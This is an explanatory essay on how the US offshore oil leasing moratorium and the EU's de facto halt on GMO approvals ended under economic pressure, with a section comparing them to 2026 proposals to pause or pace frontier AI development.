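# Moratoria ended by economic pressure: US offshore drilling, European GMO approvals and the case of an AI pause

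## What the two moratoria were and what an AI pause would be

A moratorium halts an activity, and those who impose it present the halt as temporary, whether or not they set an end date. Governments tend to impose one when an activity looks risky and the existing rules for it look inadequate. Two long moratoria on commercially valuable activities ended in the 2000s under economic pressure. In the United States, Congress allowed a ban on new oil and gas leasing off most of the coast to expire in September 2008, after oil prices had reached a record. The European Union began approving genetically modified products again in 2004, while a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina was before the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between its member governments. Both episodes are relevant to a newer proposal to pause, or at least slow, the development of the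 most capable AI systems.

### Offshore leasing in the United States

The American moratorium applied to the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control, which in most places runs from 3 to 200 nautical miles offshore. An oil company needs a federal lease to drill there. From fiscal year 1982, Congress included a clause in the Interior Department's yearly spending law that barred the department from spending money on leasing in named areas. From 1990, a separate presidential order closed much of the same seabed. Together, the two measures stopped new leasing along the Atlantic and Pacific coasts (Humphries 2008, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*). President George W. Bush lifted the presidential order on 14 July 2008. The spending clause lapsed on 30 September, when Congress passed a stopgap budget without it.

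The ban did not cover the main producing waters off Texas and Louisiana, where drilling continued throughout. The area it covered ranged from 8 million acres in the North Atlantic in 1986–88 to 84 million acres in several regions in 1990, according to *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty 2011), a Congressional Research Service report. By 2008, according to Humphries's figures, more than three quarters of the offshore acreage in the government's inventory was off limits, but that acreage held only about a fifth of the oil that geologists expected companies to find and recover offshore (roughly 18 of 84 billion barrels).

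Accounts differ slightly on how long the congressional ban lasted. Humphries dates it from 1981, and Hagerty counts about 27 years, while Hagerty (2010), an earlier edition of the same report, counts 26. All three refer to the same series of laws, the first of which covered the fiscal year that began in October 1981. The suspension of deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which many people also remember as a "drilling moratorium", was a different and much shorter measure.

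### Approvals of GMO products in the European Union

The European moratorium concerned genetically modified organisms (GMOs), in practice mainly crops such as maize, soy and rapeseed. Under EU law nobody may sell or plant a GMO until the authorities have assessed its risks and approved it. The EU authorised 18 GMOs between 1994 and 1998, according to a Canadian government chronology, *Canada Initiates WTO Proceedings against the European Union on GMOs*. After an approval in October 1998, it authorised no others for more than five years. In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GMO products and tracing them through the supply chain. Products that already had EU approval kept it, although six governments banned some of them in their own countries.

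This halt was a de facto moratorium, meaning one that officials or governments produce by not taking the decisions that would let an activity go on. No law or formal decision declared it. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, calls this paradoxical because the EU had a legal regime for letting safe products onto the market and had never formally suspended it, yet the products were held up. Member states kept asking applicants for more information. In some cases a product cleared the entire procedure and the national authority then withheld its final consent.

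The EU rejected the word "moratorium" and conceded only that approvals had slowed. The three experts on the WTO panel that heard the complaint disagreed. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, they found that the halt was "general" because it applied to every application pending in August 2003, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision by the member states to give no more approvals until they had agreed on a stricter system.

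Nobody formally declared the European moratorium on GMO approvals, so it has no official start date. The governments that complained to the WTO dated it from October 1998, the month of the last approval. The WTO panel found that it ran from June 1999, the month of the five-country declaration, to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the US trade representative's office. The panel was judging only the period up to August 2003, when the WTO set it up. The first new approvals came in 2004.

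| | US offshore leasing | EU approvals of GMO products |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1981 (spending clause); 1990 (presidential order) | October 1998 (last approval) or June 1999 (five-country declaration) |
| Came under pressure | 2008: oil prices at a record | May 2003: first formal step in the WTO complaint |
| Ended | July 2008 (presidential order); September 2008 (spending clause) | 2004: first new approvals |
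| Later revisited | March and December 2010: Interior Department announced revised offshore policies | September 2006: WTO panel ruled on the halt |

The dates for pressure mark when it reached a critical point. Members of Congress had been proposing to lift the drilling ban for several years before 2008, with some partial successes. Exporters had been criticizing the EU well before 13 May 2003, when the United States and Canada requested formal consultations, according to USTR's *GMOs (Biotech Products)*.

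### An AI pause, and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI pause would halt the training or release of models beyond some level of capability or computing power. Like the older moratoria, it would stop new activity and leave existing activity in place. Models already in use could stay in use, just as the wells off Louisiana kept producing.

Pacing, by contrast, means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did much to popularize the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls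 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not take the lead, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely.

Others want the pause itself. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, seeking an international deal with China during the pause, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States could manage alone given its lead over China.

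A measure called a pause can slow AI less than one called pacing. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with wide error bars, but the gap between them is large enough that the second measure would probably cause the longer delay.

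In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei published the first essay, days after a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call for a slowdown almost at once (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The three men endorsed pacing, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles even to that: competition at home and with China, the profit motive, pushback from President Trump, and the stock market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing.

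The order of events here differs from the older cases. The drilling ban had been in place for a quarter of a century when the pressure on it peaked, and the GMO halt had been in place for more than four years. With AI, the pressure already exists, but an industry-wide pause is still only a proposal.

### How a moratorium can end

Much depends on the default outcome, which is what happens to a moratorium if nobody acts. Some expire and others continue. The spending clause in the United States was of the first kind, since Congress had to pass it again every year. The European halt was of the second, since a product without approval stayed off the market for as long as the authorities did nothing. Either way, a moratorium can end by one of four routes:

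- Expiry. A time limit runs out and nobody renews the measure, as happened to the American spending clause on 30 September 2008.
- Repeal. Someone with the authority to do so cancels the measure early. Bush ended the presidential order this way in July 2008, when it still had about four years to run.
- A ruling against it. A court or tribunal finds the halt unlawful. This may reopen nothing by itself, because the government that lost still has to comply.
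- Officials resuming decisions. A de facto moratorium leaves nothing on the books to repeal, so it is over once the authorities start approving things again. The European halt ended like this in 2004.

The European case also produced a ruling. In September 2006 the WTO panel reported that the halt had caused "undue delay", the test in WTO rules for approval procedures that take longer than a government can justify. Approvals had resumed two years earlier, so the panel recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with its obligations "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a note from the American Society of International Law, treats that wording as open to question. If a tribunal can rule on a halt that has ended, on the grounds that it might return, it can do so for almost any past violation.

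A moratorium can also end only partly. In 2003 Congress dropped one Alaskan basin from the spending clause at the request of the state's delegation. A 2006 law opened 5.8 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico but closed nearly all of the eastern Gulf until 2022, so those waters stayed closed when the yearly ban lapsed in 2008.

### Cause and effect

Whether outside pressure caused each moratorium to end is a separate question from whether its formal end changed anything in practice.

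Timing alone does not show what ended either moratorium. In Europe, the five governments had tied their halt to new rules on labelling and traceability, which were in place by late 2003, a few months after the WTO set up its panel. Murphy and Levidow write in *Introduction* that politicians had made clear from the outset that the halt would last until new legislation restored public confidence. On that account, approvals would have restarted at around the same time without the WTO complaint. The American ban lapsed after a record run in oil prices, but also during a banking crisis and a presidential campaign. Hagerty adds another influence, the argument that other coastal countries were opening their waters and the United States should not fall behind.

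The formal end of the American ban allowed leasing but did not require it. In May 2011, more than two and a half years later, Hagerty reported some preliminary steps in the reopened areas but no lease sales. In Europe, approvals did resume, but opposition continued. Wüger found in 2006 that national governments still regularly failed to get enough votes to approve or reject a product, and that every approval since the restart had come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, acting alone. The national bans on EU-approved products also remained, even though the EU's own scientific committees had found no justification for them.

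## How each moratorium was kept in force and who could end it

### The yearly spending ban

An American government department may spend only the money that Congress grants it, and Congress can attach conditions to the grant. The ban on offshore leasing was one such condition, called an appropriations rider. The Interior Department kept its legal power to lease the seabed but could not spend money on using it. According to Humphries, the rider covered preparatory "pre-leasing" work as well as the lease sales themselves. In 2007 Congress used the same device to stop the department from finishing its rules for leasing oil shale land in the West, according to *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources*, a background briefing from September 2008.

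A rider expires with the budget that carries it. The US fiscal year ends on 30 September, so every year supporters of the drilling ban had to get the clause into the next Interior bill, pass that bill through the House and the Senate, and obtain the president's signature. If they didn't, leasing became legal again on 1 October. *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling*, from the office of Congressman Gene Taylor, a Mississippi Democrat, explains that the ban would lapse in 2008 because Congress had not passed an Interior bill for the new year. A stopgap budget could have extended the ban, but Congress left the rider out.

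Congress passed the rider for 27 fiscal years in a row, and four presidents signed it. It lasted partly because it was attached to a bill that had to pass. A president cannot strike one clause from a bill, so a president who disliked the ban could only veto the department's whole budget. Members of Congress who disliked it faced a similar choice unless they could win a majority to remove the clause.

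Support for the ban also depended more on a member's coastline than on party. In 1981 the rider covered only Northern California. Almost every member of the California delegation backed it, a Republican Senate passed it, and President Reagan signed it. The following year Congress added Central California, and the House accepted an amendment from Jim Courter, a New Jersey Republican, to prohibit leases off his state. In 1983 Congress added Southern California, Florida's Gulf coast and Georges Bank, off New England, with Republicans and Democrats from California and Florida pushing for the additions. Each new stretch of coast gave another state's delegation a reason to vote for renewal.

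Yearly renewal also gave the ban's opponents regular chances to shrink it. In 1985, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel began negotiating with Congress for permission to lease a few tracts in exchange for closing many other areas. The law for fiscal year 1987 only postponed lease sales near California until 1989, when Reagan would be out of office. The closed area changed accordingly. Hagerty lists it as 35 million acres in 1983, 54 million in 1984, 45 million in 1985, and 8 million in each of the next three years.

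It was back up to 33 million acres in 1989 and 84 million in 1990. The chronology from Taylor's office links the expansion to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989. The spill may well explain the jump to 84 million, but if Hagerty's figures are for fiscal years, as they appear to be, it cannot explain the earlier rise to 33 million, because the 1989 fiscal year began in October 1988.

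After that the list barely changed, even during twelve years of Republican majorities in Congress. From 1991 to 2007 the rider covered all waters except those off Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi and parts of Alaska. According to the September 2008 briefing, nearly 86 percent of the outer continental shelf was closed, somewhat above Humphries's figure.

The ban caused problems for both companies and officials. The Interior Department has to schedule its lease sales in advance, typically in five-year programmes (Congressional Research Service, *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program*, 2022), but Congress rewrote the ban each year. Hagerty reports that the uncertainty disrupted many projects. Some companies already held leases in areas that Congress then closed, and they sued to make the government buy the leases back. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush agreed to pay Chevron,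 Conoco and Murphy $115 million to give up leases off the Florida Panhandle. The president's brother Jeb, then governor of Florida, had urged the government to negotiate.

Opponents of the ban tried to win over the coastal states whose delegations kept renewing it. In October 2005 the House Resources Committee approved a plan to let states opt out of the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* (2005). States that agreed to leasing would have received a larger share of the royalties. The plan required a new law, and passing one is much harder than letting a ban expire. But the ban could expire only in a year when its supporters could not, or would not, make the budget depend on its renewal.

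### The presidential withdrawal and the 2006 Gulf law

Two other measures closed parts of the same seabed, and neither needed yearly renewal.

A presidential withdrawal is an order that closes areas of the outer continental shelf to oil and gas leasing under section 12(a) of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main law on offshore leasing. President George H. W. Bush used this power in June 1990 to close the waters off California, Florida and New England for ten years, and in 1998 President Clinton extended the closure to 2012. The rider for fiscal year 1991 added one-year bans on areas that Bush had left out, including Bristol Bay in Alaska and the Atlantic from New Jersey to Maryland. Over time, the rider and the withdrawal came to cover mostly the same areas, and in January 2007 President George W. Bush adjusted the withdrawal to match changes that Congress had made in Alaska and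 the Gulf.

The overlap gave the ban some protection, because lifting one measure did not allow leasing while the other was in force. When Bush ended the withdrawal in July 2008, the rider still prevented leasing in the same waters. Unlike the rider, the withdrawal needed no renewal to stay in force until 2012, but a president could end it by signing a short memorandum, without asking Congress.

The Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act of 2006 was harder to undo than either. Congress passed it in that December's lame-duck session. In exchange for opening part of the central Gulf, it closed the eastern Gulf within 125 miles of Florida, along with a part of the central Gulf within 100 miles of the state, until 30 June 2022. The closure did not depend on a budget, and ending it early would have required another law, passed by both chambers and either signed by the president or enacted over a veto.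 The act also let companies that already held leases in the closed areas exchange them for credits against what they owed on other leases in the Gulf. Hagerty counts 85 eligible leases and estimates the total value at a little over $60 million.

High oil prices in 2008 put pressure on all three measures. The withdrawal and the rider were gone by the end of September, but the Gulf law stayed in force. This is some evidence that the legal form of a ban matters, but Florida's politicians had fought to keep rigs away from their Gulf coast since 1983 and might have saved a weaker measure too.

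### How the EU approved a GMO product

The European halt took place inside an approval procedure, so the procedure has to come first. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) set the rules that applied until October 2002. Approval of a product for sale went as follows:

1. The company applied to the national authority of the country where it first meant to sell the product. It supplied an assessment of the risks to health and the environment, and a proposed label.
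2. The authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to send it to the European Commission with a favourable opinion. The clock stopped whenever the authority was waiting for further information from the company.
3. The Commission passed the file to the other member states, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If none did, the first authority gave its consent, and the product could go on sale throughout the EU.
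4. If a state objected and the authorities could not settle the matter among themselves, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of member states' representatives. They cast weighted votes, with more for the larger countries. If a qualified majority backed the draft, the Commission adopted it.
5. If the committee rejected the draft or reached no opinion, the Commission had to send a proposal "without delay" to the Council, where the member states' ministers vote. The Council also needed a qualified majority.
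6. If the Council had not acted after three months, the proposed measures "shall be adopted by the Commission".
7. The authority that had received the original application then had to give its written consent.

A single objection was thus enough to move the decision on a product from national officials to the EU as a whole. The procedure then favoured reaching a decision, because if the governments kept disagreeing, the matter passed to the Commission to decide.

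National authorities had fixed deadlines, although they could extend the 90 days by asking more questions. The Commission had no deadline for putting a draft to the committee, and its own official chaired the committee and could set the time limit for the vote. Where the rules required action "without delay", they set no number of days. An applicant could therefore wait a long time without anyone missing a deadline.

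A government that had failed to block a product's approval could still provisionally ban the product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to think it risky. The EU was then supposed to decide within three months, through the same procedure of committee, Council and Commission, whether the ban could stay.

The Commission already had a recent example of how badly forcing through a product could go. *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU* (Tiberghien and Papic, 2006) recounts how the EU approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis over the winter of 1996–97, despite strong opposition from Austria, Britain, Denmark and Sweden. Austria, Italy and Luxembourg promptly banned it. In April 1997 EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but the Council refused to decide the matter, and in September the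 Commission was still demanding that the three countries drop their bans.

### The June 1999 declarations

Public distrust of food regulators was high by then. The main cause was BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people caught from infected beef. In *The Looming US-EU Conflict Over Plant Biotechnology and Trade*, a speech for the European Commission's delegation in Washington, Van der Haegen (2002) also pointed to a scandal over HIV-infected blood and to the discovery of dioxin in food in 1999. Each time, politicians had wrongly told the public that there was no danger. None of this involved genetic modification, but GMO products reached European shops at the height of the BSE crisis. In an EU poll of December 2001, 71 percent of respondents did not want GMO food and 95 percent wanted the right to choose. The poll shows that opposition lasted, but it is weaker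 evidence of how strong opposition was in 1999, because it came two and a half years after the declarations.

Ministers also had new scientific findings to cite. According to European Sources Online, Greece, which had promoted the declaration beforehand, relied on an American study suggesting that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill butterflies, and on advice from the Commission's top scientific committee against using antibiotic-resistance genes as markers in modified products.

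Environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise the directive. Two groups of governments issued statements, both in eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary copy.

Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, the five countries that promised to have new authorisations suspended, called on the Commission to submit without delay full draft rules on the labelling and traceability of GMOs and products derived from them. They said the system needed to be tighter and more open, and that the confidence of the public and the market had to be restored.

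Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden chose different words. They promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said that they would not authorise any GMO until someone had demonstrated that it had no adverse effect on health or the environment. They would also apply the planned new labelling and traceability principles at once, as far as the law allowed. (The *Chronology* that the Canadian government compiled for its WTO complaint leaves Spain out of this group, but the statement itself names it.)

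The seven governments were milder in one respect, since they judged products one at a time and did not announce a general suspension. But their test could be harder to pass. The five had said they would end their opposition once certain rules were adopted, while the seven wanted proof that a product would do no harm, and a government that prefers not to approve a product can always judge such proof incomplete.

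Neither statement was a Council decision. Tiberghien and Papic write that the Council "adopted a moratorium" at this meeting, but BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999), published three days later, reported that ministers had rejected French and Greek calls for one. In Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999), Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, calls the result "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that". Britain, which signed neither text, argued that a halt to new decisions would break existing European law and could lead producers to sue.

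### The vote arithmetic

The EU then had 15 members with 87 votes between them. A qualified majority required 62, so any group of governments with 26 votes was a blocking minority. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30. The other ten governments had 57 votes, five short of what they needed to approve anything.

If Greece had dropped out, the remaining four countries would have had 25 votes, one too few. Losing either France or Italy would have left the group with only 20. It could have lost Denmark or Luxembourg and still had enough votes, but not both.

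Later statements drew in more governments, and the Canadian *Chronology* lists them by name. Adding up their votes gives the following:

| Statement | Governments | Votes out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999: suspend new approvals until labelling and traceability rules exist | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | 30 |
| June 1999: no approval without proof of safety | Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | 39 |
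| October 2001: no approvals before labelling and traceability rules are in place | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | 41 |
| January 2003: no seeds for planting before rules on growing GMO and other crops side by side | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden | 53 |

In June 1999, the Greek government could have broken the declared block by changing its position. By October 2001, no single government could do so. If either France or Italy had left, the remaining seven countries would still have had 31 votes, enough to maintain the block.

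By 2000 the original five governments had added a demand for rules on who would pay for environmental damage. In December 2002, when agreement on labelling and traceability was close, Denmark wanted to keep the moratorium until those rules existed. Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, complained that some governments would "take every chance to move the goal posts". No law had declared the moratorium, so no text set the conditions for ending it.

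### The Commission's part

The five governments' 30 votes could not have kept the moratorium in force by themselves. A blocking minority could stop the Council from approving a product, but could not make it reject one. Under the directive, the Commission "shall" adopt its own proposal after three months of deadlock, with no exception for controversial products. If the Commission had followed this procedure for each blocked application, the votes would only have delayed approval.

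So the halt also depended on the Commission holding back, and its public position in 1999 was contradictory. In June, The Independent reported that the Commission had put new applications on hold after the butterfly research. A spokesman for Ritt Bjerregaard, the acting environment commissioner, said the planned declaration would reflect current practice, because "there isn't and won't be a sufficient majority for new products". That was probably true, but under the directive the lack of a majority was no reason to stop. After the declarations, the Commission objected to a general suspension. BioWorld, a biotechnology trade publication, quoted it as saying it had "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures set out in the directive". CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy* (1999) adds that Bjerregaard asked the governments to explain their positions.

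The Commission then spent three years trying to persuade ministers to restart approvals. One of its plans was to apply the new labelling and traceability rules as soon as governments and the European Parliament had agreed on them. The Irish Times' *EU plan to lift moratorium on GM crops draws sharp criticism* notes that this would have avoided a wait of up to two years for national laws. BioWorld reported that ministers meeting in Paris in 2000 welcomed the Commission's proposals but found them insufficient. In October 2001 Wallström pleaded with ministers for a fresh start, without success. A year later a Commission spokeswoman was still saying that the moratorium had no legal basis and was "a political problem".

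These look like real attempts to end the halt, but the Commission was asking for consent it did not legally need for products at the last stage. Van der Haegen told the Washington audience in 2002 that five member states had blocked the process, and did not mention the Commission's own duty to decide. In March 2003, with 19 applications pending, Wallström told ministers that the committee responsible for them would not meet before October. Part of that delay was legitimate, because the stricter directive that replaced the 1990 one had taken effect only in October 2002 and required companies to supply more information.

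The WTO panel left open how to divide the responsibility. According to InforMEA's summary, acts or omissions by the five states "and/or the European Commission" had prevented approvals. The text of the directive supports holding both responsible for any product that had reached the committee. The Commission's restraint is understandable, though. It had seen what followed the approval of the Novartis maize, and it would have been repeatedly overruling governments that together represented most of the EU's voters.

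The Commission could do nothing for an application that a national authority was still holding up with questions. Even after a favourable decision in Brussels, a product still needed written consent from the authority that had first received the application. In March 2000 the European Court of Justice ruled that France had had no right to suspend approval of three maize strains that the EU had already cleared. The ruling confirmed that national authorities had to give this consent, but a company had to be willing to go to court and wait for a ruling to enforce that duty.

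### Who had to act, and who could end it alone

| Measure | If nobody acted | Who had to act to keep it going | Who could end it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spending rider | Lapsed on 30 September each year | House, Senate and president, every year | Either chamber, by refusing to pass the clause; the president, by a veto that Congress failed to override |
| US presidential withdrawal | Continued until 2012 | Nobody | The president |
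| 2006 Gulf law | Continued until 30 June 2022 | Nobody | Nobody; it took a new law |
| EU halt on GMO approvals | Continued in practice | Governments with at least 26 votes, together with the Commission | The Commission, for products that had reached the Council |

The rider had the least favourable default for its supporters. They needed three separate agreements each year to keep it, and opponents could end it by breaking any one of them once. It survived because whoever refused the clause risked being blamed for holding up a department's budget. Outside pressure could end it without producing a majority for drilling, by making the clause more trouble to its supporters than it was worth for one September.

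The EU halt is harder to classify because the default in practice was the opposite of the one in the rules. Under the rules, an application that divided the governments ended in approval. In practice it stalled, because the Commission had a duty to take the final step but did not, and for years nobody forced it to. Waiting required no vote, signature or public defence of a decision. To end the halt, the Commission had to take a step that would anger several of the EU's largest members, and repeat it for every product.

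The Commission acted alone in granting all the approvals that followed the restart, nine by 2006 according to Tiberghien and Papic. This suggests that it could have acted earlier, because the 1990 directive already gave it the power to decide after a deadlock. Its decisions were easier to defend after the restart, however, with the new labelling and traceability laws in force and a WTO case pending.

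## How fuel prices ended the US drilling ban in 2008

Congress renewed the ban on offshore leasing every year from 1981 to 2007, despite several jumps in the price of oil, but did not renew it in September 2008. The common explanation is that expensive crude raised petrol prices, which shifted public opinion in favour of drilling, and politicians facing a November election responded. Most of these steps have good evidence. The last is the weakest, because a veto threat and a banking crisis also influenced Congress that month.

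### Prices and household bills

The average price of a barrel of West Texas Intermediate, the benchmark American crude oil, rose from $54.51 in January 2007 to $133.88 in June 2008, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Cushing, OK WTI Spot Price FOB* (2008). Petrol rose less steeply because its price also covers refining, distribution and tax. Regular petrol rose from $2.27 a gallon in January 2007 to $4.09 in July 2008, an increase of 80 percent, according to the agency's *Motor Gasoline Retail Prices, U.S. City Average* (2009).

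A round-number example illustrates the effect on a family budget. A household with two cars, each driven 12,000 miles a year at 20 miles to the gallon, burns 1,200 gallons a year, or 100 a month.

| Month | Crude, per barrel | Regular petrol, per gallon | Household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | $54.51 | $2.27 | $227 |
| July 2007 | $74.12 | $2.96 | $296 |
| December 2007 | $91.69 | $3.02 | $302 |
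| March 2008 | $105.45 | $3.26 | $326 |
| June 2008 | $133.88 | $4.07 | $407 |
| July 2008 | $133.37 | $4.09 | $409 |
| August 2008 | $116.67 | $3.79 | $379 |
| September 2008 | $104.11 | $3.70 | $370 |
| October 2008 | $76.61 | $3.17 | $317 |
| November 2008 | $57.31 | $2.15 | $215 |
| December 2008 | – | $1.69 | $169 |

At the peak, the household was paying $113 a month more for fuel than a year earlier. The peak was short, so its fuel for all of 2008 cost about $3,920, only some $560 more than in 2007. The example also assumes that nobody drove less, but in a Quinnipiac poll in May 2008, 61 percent of voters said they had cut back significantly on driving.

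### Public opinion

Most Americans polled supported more drilling a month before the Republican leadership made it a campaign issue. Gallup's *Majority of Americans Support Drilling in Off-Limits Areas* reports a mid-May survey in which 57 percent approved. Gallup had never asked the question in that form before, so the result could not show whether petrol prices had changed anyone's mind.

In February 2008, 35 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that expanding energy exploration mattered more than conservation and regulation. By late June, the figure was 47 percent. It rose from 26 to 51 percent among people under 30 and from 22 to 45 percent among liberals. Democrats, at 46 percent, were now slightly more likely than Republicans to put exploration first.

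Canter (2008), a writer for the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in *The Problem with the Pew Poll* that the result came mainly from how Pew framed its questions. The framing could well have raised support, because the question offered only two choices and grouped drilling with new power plants. But framing is a poor explanation for why support rose 12 points in four months when Pew repeated the same question.

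The longer trend is a better reason for caution. Pew had found 44 percent for exploration in May 2001 and 41 percent in February 2006, so the June 2008 figure was a record by only three points. Much of the rise since February 2008 reversed an earlier fall.

By late July, support for offshore drilling itself was higher still. Rooney (2008), in *Americans favor offshore drilling*, reported a CNN poll that found a clear majority in favour, and the Environmental News Network's *Poll* gives the exact split as 69 to 30. The wording of the main polls differed a good deal:

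| Dates (2008) | Poll and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 May | Gallup, 1,013 adults | Allow drilling in "coastal and wilderness areas now off-limits"? | 57% for |
| 18–29 June | Pew, 2,004 adults, about half of whom got this question | Which matters more: exploration, drilling and power plants, or conservation and regulation? | 47% to 45% |
| Late July | CNN, 1,041 adults, about half of whom got this question | Favour or oppose more offshore drilling? | 69% to 30% |
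| 15–19 August | CBS News and The New York Times, 1,012 adults | Favour more drilling off the coast, or are "the costs and risks" too great? | 62% to 28% |

Only one large survey asked about the ban by name. From 24 June to 23 September, it asked whether people favoured or opposed "lifting the federal ban on oil drilling", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Variable CFa09 detail*. The centre's *Chapter 5 Appendix* puts support for lifting the ban at 66 percent, with 47 percent strongly in favour. These figures may cover only white respondents, as a neighbouring table in the appendix does.

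Support for drilling was broad, but many people preferred other responses to high energy prices. In June, NBC News and The Wall Street Journal asked registered voters to pick one of five responses, and 16 percent picked offshore exploration while 27 percent picked wind and solar power. Support was also weaker among people living near the closed waters. A Field Poll, reported in a newspaper on 17 July and quoted by Media Matters, found that Californians still opposed drilling off their own coast by 51 percent to 43, although opposition had softened.

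Earlier polls from California also provide some evidence that petrol prices affect opinion on drilling. *Support for Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling among the California Public* examines Field Institute polls of 485 to 1,034 adults, taken between 1977 and 2001, and describes a surge in support during the rapid rise in petrol prices of 2000 and 2001.

Support for offshore drilling stayed high after petrol prices fell. In mid-November 2008, when petrol cost little more than half its July price, Rasmussen Reports found that 68 percent of voters backed offshore drilling as a way to keep petrol prices down. It found the same share in December 2009. High prices seem to have changed some people's minds for longer than the prices lasted, or else the campaign had turned drilling into a question of party loyalty. The polls cannot distinguish between these explanations.

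### The campaign against the ban

On 1 May 2008 Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, introduced a bill to lift the ban. He later recalled that few people gave it much chance. On 16 June John McCain, the presumptive Republican presidential nominee, proposed lifting the ban, which he had earlier supported. The same week, President George W. Bush called on Congress to end it. The Washington Times (2008) reported that both presidential campaigns regarded petrol prices as the dominant issue of the election.

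Bush lifted the presidential withdrawal on 14 July, a week after the weekly average price of regular petrol peaked at $4.11 a gallon (Energy Information Administration, *What was the highest U.S. average retail price of regular gasoline?*, 2012). The order opened no waters to drilling while the spending clause remained, but Democrats could no longer answer that the president had a ban of his own. Only Congress, where they had the majority in both houses, was now keeping the Atlantic and Pacific coasts closed.

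Democrats replied with "use it or lose it", the argument that companies should drill on the leases they already held before asking for more. Humphries counts 67 million acres of federal oil and gas leases that were not in production, about half of them offshore. Two House bills would have refused new leases to companies that were not developing their old ones. Both received majorities, 223 to 195 on 26 June and 244 to 173 on 17 July, but failed because Democratic leaders had brought them up under a procedure that requires two-thirds of the vote. The procedure also allows no amendments, so Republicans could not use either bill to force a vote on the drilling ban.

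House committee staff claimed that the idle leases could yield 4.8 million barrels a day, which would have almost doubled American output, then 5.1 million. Critics called the figure unattainable. Nobody could say how many leases companies were deliberately holding back. As Humphries explains, a lease without a well might be waiting for a rig, a permit or the end of a lawsuit, or might have no oil worth producing, and the government had published no data to distinguish these cases.

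Congress began a five-week recess in early August without voting on the ban. House Republicans stayed behind and gave daily speeches on the House floor demanding that Speaker Nancy Pelosi call members back. By mid-August, 61 percent of voters agreed that Congress should return immediately and vote on the ban, according to Rasmussen.

Republicans also saw that they could use the expiry date. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 4 August that some were ready to vote against funding the government unless Democrats dropped the ban from the budget. "I can't vote for anything that has a ban in it," said Senator Jim DeMint of South Carolina. Democrats held only 51 of the 100 Senate seats, and 41 senators could block a spending bill. The plan was risky because many voters had blamed Republicans for the 1995 government shutdown, but the polls on drilling encouraged these Republicans to think that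 voters would blame Democrats this time.

Pelosi softened her opposition in August, saying that a coming energy bill might open parts of the outer continental shelf. About the same time, at least 16 senators from both parties proposed lifting the bans in the eastern Gulf and off Virginia, the Carolinas and Georgia. In the first week of September, McCain's running mate Sarah Palin, the governor of Alaska, spoke at the Republican convention to chants of "drill, baby, drill". A senior Senate Republican aide told The Washington Times (2008) that Palin had "changed the calculus" and that energy was hurting Democrats in both state races and the presidential race. The aide had a partisan interest in saying so, but Pelosi's change of position suggests that Democrats were worried too.

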